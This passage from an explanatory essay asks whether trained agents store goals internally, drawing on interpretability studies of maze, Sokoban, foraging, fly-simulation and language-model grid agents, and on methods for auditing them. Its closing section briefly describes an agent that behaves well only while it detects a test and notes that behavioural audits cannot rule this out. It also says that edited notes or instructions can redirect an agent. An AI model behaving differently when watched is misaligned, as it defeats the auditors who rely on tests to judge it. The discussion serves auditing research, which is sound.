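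One of their own results fits this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector as the network ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, and often made it behave as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese, although one might expect it to if the vector measured how strongly the network was drawn to cheese.

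The corner is a better candidate for a stored goal, since the reward that used to be there is gone. Mini and colleagues made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version of it that extended higher up at the top right. Adding this vector made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Since the two mazes differ in shape, the vector may represent how far the maze extends, and the tendency to go to its far corner may lie in the weights.

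### Plans in a box-pushing game

Two studies from 2025 looked for plans, using the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player cannot pull them, so one careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a recurrent network that had learned the box-pushing game Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own future moves. The decoded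 directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before its first move.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk to the boxes and 200 in which it had to push a box along one of the routes. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle.

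| Network layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates show that the decoded plans influence what the agent does. The plan is also distinct from the goal, because in every successful trial the edits changed the route but the boxes still ended up on the targets.

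Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a network of the same design and could read much of its plan without probes. In 59 of the 96 channels of its hidden state, a high activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Eight channels hold the next action, and another eight hold the locations of targets, boxes and the agent. They could not interpret the remaining 21.

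To check these labels, they erased what chosen channels carried over from one step to the next, while letting the network recompute those channels from what it had just seen. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the network's puzzle-solving rate by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

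They also overwrote the channels to change the agent's next action. This worked in 99.7% of cases for one set of next-action channels, 86.3% for the channels that hold the paths of boxes, and 53.2% for the channels that hold the agent's own path. The agent-path channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

The network builds its paths from both ends. Some connections detect a box or target and activate path channels beside it. Others extend these short segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps so that a different path can form. If two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by multiplying the extending connections by 1.4, which allowed a network trained on 10-by-10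 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

This network represents far more than the circle-catcher does. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, separate channels store the later move until the first box has passed. A path that leads a box to a particular target is also a modest goal representation, because it specifies where the box should end up and helps to get it there. Bush and colleagues saw their agent change which target it planned to use for a box.

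The overall aim of getting boxes onto targets, by contrast, comes from the weights, which start backward paths at the targets. The location channels register where the targets are, which the network can see on the board. As in Beer's agent, the aim never changes, so no activation has to represent it. A researcher might still locate the aim in the connections that respond to targets, and could test this by altering them so that paths grew from some other kind of square. The interventions described here changed routes and moves, but not what counts as a solved puzzle.

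### States that foretell success or a turn

Internal states can predict an agent's future without containing a plan. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained agents to forage on a small grid with three resources and three threats. The agents received noisy cues about the nearest resource and the nearest threat, and had to keep their energy from running out. Some had ordinary recurrent networks, and others had networks whose neurons fire in discrete spikes.

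A probe on states from early in an episode could predict whether the agent would finish the task safely and efficiently. Hayes scored the probe by the chance that it ranks a random successful episode above a random unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe scored 0.802 on the best agent.

An agent that is low on energy and close to a threat will probably do badly whatever it is trying to achieve, so its situation carries information about value that a probe could learn. The probe's average scores support this suspicion, at 0.760 on the agents' internal dynamics and about 0.757 on their observations alone.

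Hayes also disabled parts of the trained agents. Preventing the spiking neurons from carrying charge over from one moment to the next lowered the rate of successful episodes by 0.447, and zeroing the sensor for contact with a resource lowered it by 0.373. This shows that the agents need their memory and that sensor, but not that either one holds a goal. Hayes describes the result as "distributed control regimes" and does not claim to have located a goal.

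*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "goals" for rewards that are outside the trained network. The researchers trained networks to control a simulated fruit fly with a realistic body, using twenty different rewards for exploring, such as one for reaching unfamiliar states. Like Beer's scoring program, these rewards shape the network during training and are absent during testing.

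The researchers held the simulated fly in place on a ball in darkness, as in an experiment on real flies, and tried to predict the direction of a turn from the network's states 15 to 8 seconds earlier. For the best method, DIAYN, the prediction was 82.1% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Recordings from one region of the real fly's brain gave 66.5%. But movements in the same period also predicted the turns, with 74.7% accuracy for the DIAYN agents and 60.5% for the real flies. Nine of the twenty methods produced agents that never turned or turned only one way.

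DIAYN trains a single network to behave in many different ways, called skills. A program gives the network a label for one skill and rewards it when a second network can guess the label from its behaviour. In the test, the network received the same label as an input throughout each half-hour run. Some skills mostly produced left turns and others right turns, so a decoder that could tell from the states which skill was active could make a good guess at the next turn, even many seconds ahead.

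Kutscher and colleagues offer much the same explanation, that the states reflect a persistent strategy. A persistent tendency to turn left predicts where an agent will go without representing a place it is trying to reach. Their evidence also comes from decoding, which leaves open whether the states that predict a turn help to cause it.

### A search through a thousand classifiers

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these searches may be looking for something that is not there, for two main reasons. First, different systems, and even different mechanisms in one system, may pursue the same goal in very different ways, so a probe may have no single pattern to find. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the agent. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its goal is cheese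 because of the world it lives in, and nothing inside it distinguishes cheese from other yellow things.

Gallagher and Beer's five evolved walkers did the same task with different mechanisms, which supports the first reason. A probe trained on one network may therefore be useless on another. But each network could still store its goal in one place, and researchers could find it by studying that network.

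The maze network is a real counterpart of the yellow-seeking mouse. Its training was consistent with both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", and only new mazes distinguished the two. The mouse example shows that researchers can easily mislabel an internal state, but not that the state is missing, since a state representing something yellow could be located in one place in the mouse's brain and guide its search.

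Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks to sort data points into two classes. Each network learned one of two tasks, which differed in the pairs of bell-shaped clusters that the points came from. They then tested whether a probe could identify the task from a network's raw weights. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this may reflect which patterns their probes learn easily, but they think it shows that networks do not directly encode goals.

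A simple example shows how a probe can fail even though the weights contain the answer. Suppose one task is to separate points on the left from points on the right, and the other is to separate lower points from upper points. A network multiplies a point's horizontal position by a weight a and its vertical position by a weight b, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a third weight c. Training on the first task can produce a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 or, equally well, a = −1, b = 0, c = −1, because the two minus signs cancel. Training on the second can produce a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 or a = 0, b = −1, c = −1.

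If both solutions are equally common, each weight averages zero for both tasks, and no linear probe can tell the tasks apart. A person could tell them apart by checking whether a or b is zero. A non-linear probe could learn this rule from enough data, so this case may not explain why Rajcic and Søgaard's non-linear probe also failed. But it does show that a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

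There is also a more general reason to doubt their conclusion. If networks trained on one task do badly on the other, running a network on both shows which one it learned. Its behaviour depends only on its weights and its input, so the weights must contain that information in some form. If the networks do well on both tasks, they do not differ in what they can do, and it is hard to see what difference in goals the probe was supposed to find.

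These classifiers don't act in any environment, either. A classifier receives a point and gives an answer, which doesn't affect the next point. It has no outcome to restore after a disturbance. "Goal" in this experiment means only the task the network was trained on, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent such as the Sokoban player stores a goal. It also provides no evidence about activations, where the maze and Sokoban researchers made their findings.

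Rajcic and Søgaard think measurements of goal-directedness show how well a system fits the researcher's model of it, and they do not consider such measurements fundamentally misguided. They recommend simulations in which researchers watch goal-directed behaviour emerge as agents interact with their surroundings. Beer has done something close to this, and the argument for such simulations does not depend on the classifiers.

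### A language model in a grid world

Language-model agents are a better example of goals that are partly outside the network, because they receive their goals as text. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids drawn in text characters. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. It made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and its accuracy also fell as the researchers added walls.

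The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it started to reason about a move. A non-linear probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly. It almost always marked the goal square as a goal, but often marked neighbouring squares as well. Its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

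They then compared the model's moves with the decoded maps and found that, on average, 82.5% were the best available on those maps. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This seems plausible, but on average the model's moves still fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one. Some wrong moves would also be right by chance on a map with the goal in a slightly different place, particularly on open grids, where two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

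Another decoder was used to predict the next ten moves at once. The best version identified the next move in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Guessing each move independently would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a very weak baseline because real paths often continue in the same direction for several squares. Arghal and colleagues also probed for the distance to the goal. The plan decoder's estimate of the journey's length was usually wrong but close, which suggests that the activations carry some information about how far the agent still has to go.

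The decoded goal square, like the cheese channels, represents the world, because it records where the goal is marked on the grid. The decoded moves are a plan or a next action. The distance is closer to a value, since it measures progress. Rajcic and Søgaard cite recordings from mice that show a similar pattern, in which the brain tracked progress through a task's structure without needing to represent a particular goal explicitly.

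The interventions were much less successful than the decoding. Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activations from that run into the original one. Copying them at a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers copied activations at every layer at once, either on the text of the grid or on the last piece of text before the answer.

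Even with these two exceptions, the experiments do not show that the map found with the probes guides the model's moves. Replacing everything the model computes about the text of the grid is close to giving it a different grid. The model computes its answer directly from the final activations at the last position, so replacing those produces the other run's answer. Arghal and colleagues call the patching preliminary and leave the causal link open.

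### Goals kept in the text

The weights of a language-model agent normally stay fixed while it works on a task. At each step, a program gives the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces its next move from this text. If someone changes the destination in the instructions, the agent goes somewhere else with the same weights. In this respect the instruction resembles Agent A's lamp. The agent in the world-model theorem also receives its goal again at every step.

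The model still has to build some internal state from the text to act on it, so the goal is not wholly outside the model. But that state may last only while the model is computing, and the model can rebuild it from the text at the next step. If a researcher finds an activation that stands for the destination and overwrites it during a single move, the model will compute the original destination again when it rereads its instructions, unless the program reuses the edited activations. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that similarly sees its board again at every step, and they repeated their "never" edit throughout the game.

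An edit can also have a lasting effect through the text. If it makes the agent take a different step or write a different note, the model will read that step or note from then on. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when language models play games against each other, an altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend, so measuring the effect on one decision alone can miss the effect on the whole game. The study therefore removes a piece of information from the activations and lets the game continue. This is the coupling that Beer describes, with the record of the game as part of the environment.

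Notes can work the same way as instructions. An agent that writes "search the east wing next" and reads it an hour later has kept part of its goal in the note. Someone who changes "east" to "west" may redirect the agent without touching the network. A search of the weights would find no trace of the east wing, and a search of the activations might find one only while the model was processing the note.

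However, an agent does not necessarily use the text available to it. Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which most squares were hidden until the agent came near them, and gave GPT-OSS-20B the full history of its moves. It still retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. It reasoned almost entirely about the next step from its current position. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends.

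The text also does not account for all of an agent's aims. In one of the fully visible grids, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing. GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without the key.

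The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions did not fully suppress this association. If so, the pull towards the key comes from the weights, while the goal square comes from the prompt. But the prompt also explains what a key is, so some of the pull may come from that text. Removing the explanation while leaving the key on the grid would help to separate the two sources.

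## Tests that tell a stored goal from one that depends on the environment

One way to test any agent whose goal is in doubt is to change one thing, inside the agent or outside it, and see whether the agent ends up somewhere else. For example, a researcher can delete one explanation from a language model's instructions and see whether the model still goes for a useless key. Searching the network alone gives results that are harder to interpret, because finding a goal and failing to find one each have several possible explanations.

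### What a search can rule out

If researchers look for a destination inside a network and find none, their method may have missed it, many units may each store a small part of it, or the network may store no destination and rely on its surroundings.

Researchers can check the method by trying it on a similar network in which they have installed a destination. If it fails there too, its failure on the original network is not evidence that the original lacks a stored destination.

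Researchers can check whether many units encode the destination together by running the agent towards two different places and copying its entire internal state from one run into the other. If the agent then heads for the destination of the run the state came from, the state encodes the destination. Copying smaller and smaller groups of units will then show whether a few are enough. If copying the whole state makes no difference but changing the surroundings does, the agent is probably not storing its destination in its activations. The test cannot detect a destination fixed in the weights, because both runs use the same weights.

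If the lamp on the left was always red during the probe's training, a successful probe for "going left" may only be detecting red light. Researchers can check this by putting a blue lamp on the left and seeing whether the probe still works. They can also overwrite what the probe reads and see where the agent goes.

### Moving the lamp and changing the stored number

Two of these tests are enough to tell Agent A, which compares the light on its two sides, from Agent B, which drives to a stored number. One changes the environment, and the other changes a candidate variable inside the agent. A third agent shows that researchers can still draw the wrong conclusion if they apply these tests at the wrong time.

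Agent C has Agent A's two light sensors, Agent B's position gauge and a memory for one number, which starts empty. In its first moment, it calculates the lamp's position. If L and R are the left and right readings, the lamp is (1/L − 1/R)/4 units to the right of the agent. At position 2, with the lamp at 5, the readings are 1/17 and 1/5, so the lamp is (17 − 5)/4 = 3 units away. Agent C stores 2 + 3 = 5, ignores its light sensors from then on, and drives to 5 as Agent B would.

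Every agent in this table starts at position 2, with the lamp at 5 unless someone moves it:

| What the researcher does | Agent A stops at | Agent B stops at | Agent C stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moves the lamp to 9 before the start | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Moves the lamp to 9 once the agent has set off | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Changes the stored number to 7 on the way | Has no stored number | 7 | 7 |
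| Holds the right-minus-left sensor difference at +0.1 on the way | Never stops | Has no light sensors | 5 |

A researcher who moved the lamp only before the start would class Agent C with Agent A. One who moved it only while the agent was moving would class Agent C with Agent B, and would be right that it now has a stored goal but might wrongly think that the goal was built in. The goal's origin matters to anyone who wants to change what the agent does, because Agent C can be redirected by controlling what it sees in its first moment, while Agent B's designer has to change the number.

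Agent C could also take a new reading at every step. It would then follow the lamp like Agent A, and the next reading would overwrite any single change to its stored number. The researcher would have to hold the number at 7 the whole way to send the agent there. An edit to a language model that keeps rereading its instructions would have to be maintained in the same way.

### Four more tests

The other tests require more control over the network or its surroundings. The dynamicists and those who believe in stored goals predict different results:

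| Test | If the network stores its destination | If the surroundings supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the input still and find the circuit's resting states | With no cue present, there is a separate resting state for each destination, or a continuous line of them | The resting states no longer differ by destination once the cue has gone |
| Put the same network in another body or environment | The agent still reaches the stored destination | The destination moves or disappears |
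| Cut a connection briefly | Cutting the link from the store to the motors makes the agent lose its way | Cutting the link from the senses to the motors makes it lose its way |
| Map the starting points that lead to each end state | Starting from a different internal state can change the destination | Starting from a different internal state changes at most the route |

Someone who thinks that observers ascribe goals to agents would not expect any of these tests to reveal an agent's one true goal. The tests still rule out some descriptions. For example, "it wants to be at position 5" no longer fits Agent A once the lamp has moved.

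Counting resting states is not enough to tell a stored goal from one that depends on the environment. The remembering neuron that can set Agent B's destination has two resting states without input, and the agent stops at a different place for each. Beer's circle-catcher also has several resting states for some positions of the object, but they correspond to velocities, and the agent may leave them as the object falls. Researchers therefore need to link each resting state to where the whole agent ends up.

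Changing an agent's body can reveal differences that moving the lamp does not. Suppose we double how far each agent moves for a given motor signal. Agents A and B still stop at 5, because each keeps correcting its course. Gallagher and Beer's blind agent, which must choose a distance before it moves, would travel about twice as far as it should. But when an agent stops somewhere new, that does not always mean its surroundings supply the goal. If Agent B's new body has a gauge that reads 3 units too high, it stops at 2, where the gauge reads 5. Its stored number still determines where it stops, and the researcher has changed only which position matches that number.

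With language models, it is easier to change the environment than the body. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids they gave GPT-OSS-20B, and swapped the starting square with the goal. These changes keep the task equally difficult, and they found no statistically significant change in any of their measures of behaviour. This result is good evidence against a fixed preference for one corner, like the maze network's, and is consistent with an agent that finds the marked goal in the text each time.

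Brief cuts are most useful for showing when something happens. If we disconnect Agent C's light sensors in its first moment, it has nothing to store, but disconnecting them later changes nothing, so the copying happens when disconnection stops having an effect. A cut cannot show what a connection represents, as Beer said of his own cuts. Cutting Agent A's left sensor makes it drive to the right, but that sensor does not represent "stop".

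Maps of starting points may not distinguish the agents at all if they vary only position. With the lamp at 5, all three agents reach 5 from anywhere on the line. To tell them apart, researchers also need to vary the stored number and the lamp's position. Agent A then rests in any combination where its position equals the lamp's, and Agent B in any combination where its position equals the stored number. After its first moment, Agent C rests in the same combinations as Agent B.

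### Finding the resting states of a trained network

For a trained network with hundreds of neurons, nobody can calculate the resting states by hand. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a numerical method that researchers still use. If x is the network's state and F(x) is its rate of change, they define

$$q(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

The quantity q is half the squared speed of the network's state, so it is zero exactly at fixed points, where the state does not move. The method starts from many states that the network passes through during its task and adjusts each one to make q as small as possible.

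Running the network finds its attractors but not its unstable fixed points. The remembering neuron has fixed points at 0.17, 4 and 7.83, and the one at 4 is unstable. If the neuron starts at 3 and runs normally, it falls to 0.17, but if a computer starts at 3 and reduces q, it reaches 4. The computer reaches 4 from any start between about 2.24 and 5.76.

After finding a fixed point, researchers work out how small disturbances around it grow or shrink. Close to a fixed point, a network usually behaves much like a linear system, which is far easier to analyse. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) cites a theorem that justifies this linear approximation, as long as no disturbance stays exactly the same size.

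Sussillo and Barak's clearest example is a network of 1,000 neurons that had learned to remember three bits. Brief pulses on three inputs set the bits to +1 or −1, so the network needed eight memories. From 600 starting states, the method found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state from almost every direction and repel it along one. Nobody had designed the network to have either. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse that should flip one bit, the network's state came closer to a saddle and then crossed to the other memory.

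If a network stored its destination as an attractor, finding its fixed points would give researchers a list of candidates. They could start the agent from each attractor in turn, in the same surroundings, and record where it went. The fixed points alone would not show that an attractor stands for a destination, since it might instead store the colour of the last lamp the agent encountered.

Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks produced a wave at one of 51 frequencies, depending on its input. They found a fixed point for each frequency, but each point existed only while the network received the input for that frequency. A researcher who switched the input off to study the network in isolation would have missed them.

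The method is still in use. *JEDI* (2026) applies a modified version of a later toolkit to a network trained on a memory task, to check whether a model fitted to the network's activity reproduces its fixed points. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that networks trained on the same task have very different connections but the same arrangement of fixed points. If this is generally true, analysing one network could guide the search in another, but Gallagher and Beer's walkers suggest that it may not be.

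A numerical search can also miss fixed points, because it finds only those that its starting states lead to. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes networks for which researchers can find all of them. If each neuron's response consists of two straight segments, a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of segments, about 10³⁰, and a simple method has to check each one. If the connections confine the network's activity to two dimensions, there are only on the order of 100², or 10,000, to check. A complete check gives much stronger evidence that a fixed point is absent than a failed search does, but few networks in use have such a simple structure.

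### When the network never comes to rest

A network can use a state that is not a fixed point. Suppose the remembering neuron starts at 0.17 and receives a steady input of 1.1, just strong enough to remove the lower attractor. The neuron must eventually climb to the upper one, but near 2.24 it moves so slowly that it needs more than twenty time constants to get past. In a trial of only ten time constants, it would seem to have a memory there. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost of a fixed point, and reducing q can find it because q is small there but not zero.

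Sussillo and Barak's third network, of 100 neurons, had to output the average of the last two pulses it received. It stored both values on a surface of slow points, where its state drifted too slowly to matter in a trial of about 30 seconds. They argue that few realistic tasks need a perfect memory, so training often puts no pressure on a network to form one.

Waiting for such a network to settle can even mislead. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) examined networks that had learned to track their position. When the researchers let a network run for more than about 25 extra steps, its state indicated the position less accurately, because it had drifted to fixed points irrelevant to the task.

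A network can also recall memories after their attractors have disappeared. In *Transient dynamics of associative memory models*, David Clark (2025) studied Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recall a whole pattern from part of it. In the standard version, with on-off neurons, the stored patterns stop being stable above about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or about 140 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. Clark analysed a version with graded activity and found that an overloaded network can still recall a pattern accurately for a while before its state moves away. The state changes slowly near the stored patterns, where the attractors used to be. Testing only for attractors would miss these memories.

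Beer's circle-catcher is a harder case because its input never stops changing. *Exact expression for maximum Lyapunov exponent during transients* (2026) derives a formula for how fast nearby trajectories of a network separate while the network is still computing. The formula could show when such an agent is most sensitive to a disturbance, and so when a timed cut would be most informative, but not what the agent is doing at that time.

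### Analysing the agent together with its environment

If behaviour depends on the coupling between agent and environment, researchers have to analyse the two together. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) finds that this also applies to learning. Networks whose outputs affected their later inputs learned differently from identical networks whose outputs did not, even when both reached the same solution. Researchers could identify the stages of learning from the stability of the combined system, but not from the network alone.

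Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, applied the same approach to trained agents. One kind of agent had to find its way through 10-by-10 mazes while seeing only the nine squares around it. It attempted the same maze several times in a row, going back to the start each time but keeping its memory. Once it had learned the maze, its path and internal state settled into a loop that repeated with every attempt. When the researchers disturbed its position or internal state, it returned to the loop.

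A repeating maze could impose a loop on any network, so Li and colleagues looked for loops that the agent could sustain. They started networks from 100,000 random internal states and repeatedly fed them a recorded sequence of observations. Many states settled into loops, but the researchers kept only the loops in which the network's own actions would have produced the recorded observations. They found such loops in trained networks but not in random ones.

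They then changed the internal state directly, setting the components that best matched the agent's route to their values from a successful loop and randomising the rest. The agents typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps, instead of the usual 250 or so. Randomising only the route-matching components removed this advantage. The internal state therefore contains what the agent has learned about the maze, as Agent C's stored number contains the lamp's position.

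This leaves open whether the state holds the goal's location, a route to it or the layout of the maze. Blocking the usual route would help, because an agent with only a route would get stuck or have to start exploring again, whereas one that also knew where the goal was could detour towards it. Moving the goal would also help, because an agent that had stored its location would go to the old place first. Li and colleagues also note that their loops come from tasks that restart, and that agents in continuous tasks may organise their behaviour differently.

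### How far the tests reach

Even small agents have too many possible starting points to test them all. Beer wrote that nobody could fully characterise his 16-variable coupled system. With ten values for each variable, a full map would need 10¹⁶ trials, which would take more than 300 years at a million trials per second. Beer thought such a map usually unnecessary, because the agent visits only a tiny fraction of the possible states. That is a good reason to skip the map when explaining what the agent normally does, but an auditor also needs to know what it does in states it has seldom visited.

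Researchers can make the map manageable by choosing a summary of the behaviour. Pak and colleagues had to do this when they replaced the swinging agent's one-variable nervous system with a string of tissue, which has infinitely many dimensions. Different points on the string could change their behaviour at different times, so no single bifurcation marked the change. They instead used the frequencies in the swing's motion to decide whether the system was still, swinging or chaotic. With a summary, however, researchers can miss a goal that does not affect the chosen quantity.

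Large language models add two difficulties. Holding the input fixed makes little sense for an agent that keeps track of its task through a record that grows at every step. Researchers also cannot list the environments in which people will use the model. They can rotate a grid, but no similar operation produces every kind of office, conversation or computer system that a model may encounter.

### What an auditor can conclude without finding a goal

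The circle-catcher reliably gets under circles, although nobody has found a stored goal in it. Failing to find a stored goal is therefore no evidence that a system is harmless or aimless. An auditor can still learn a lot by changing a system's environment while the system is connected to it.

The auditor can find out what the agent's end state depends on. If the end state moves with the lamp and nothing else, whoever controls the lamp controls where the agent ends up, however the network works. For a language-model agent, the equivalent of the lamp might be its instructions, its notes or the web pages it reads. People then know which inputs they need to protect or monitor, even if no one can identify an internal variable that stores the goal.

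The auditor can also test how persistently the system reaches an outcome. Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between GPT-OSS-20B and its goal, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. The instructions explained keys and doors, so this required little ingenuity, but it shows that the model would take a detour when the direct route was blocked. If a system keeps reaching the same outcome by new routes after many kinds of disturbance, an auditor should expect it to do so again in similar situations, whether or not it stores a goal.

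When a system passes every trial, what the auditor can conclude depends on how they chose the trials. If a system passes 300 random trials, its failure rate on trials of that kind is probably below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. But 300 random trials would probably have missed the weakness that Goldenberg and colleagues found in their best agent, because the situations in which it usually failed made up only 0.1% of trials. An auditor who understands the task can look for such situations deliberately, as Goldenberg and colleagues did.

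Failures are ambiguous too, since the system may be unable to produce the outcome. According to Arghal and colleagues, behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only by assuming that the agent sees everything, chooses optimally and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments freely. They doubt that these strong assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

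Behavioural tests cannot rule out behaviour that depends on a condition the auditor never varied. Suppose Agent B has a second stored number, 9, and uses it only when a warning light is off. If the light stays on throughout the audit, the agent goes to 5 in every trial, however often the auditor moves the lamp or pushes the agent off course. A system that behaves well only while it detects a test has the same structure. Because Agent B stores the second number, a search of its network could find what the behavioural tests missed. If the agent instead stopped at 9 because of some feature of an environment it had not yet entered, neither the search nor the tests would reveal this until someone tested the agent there.
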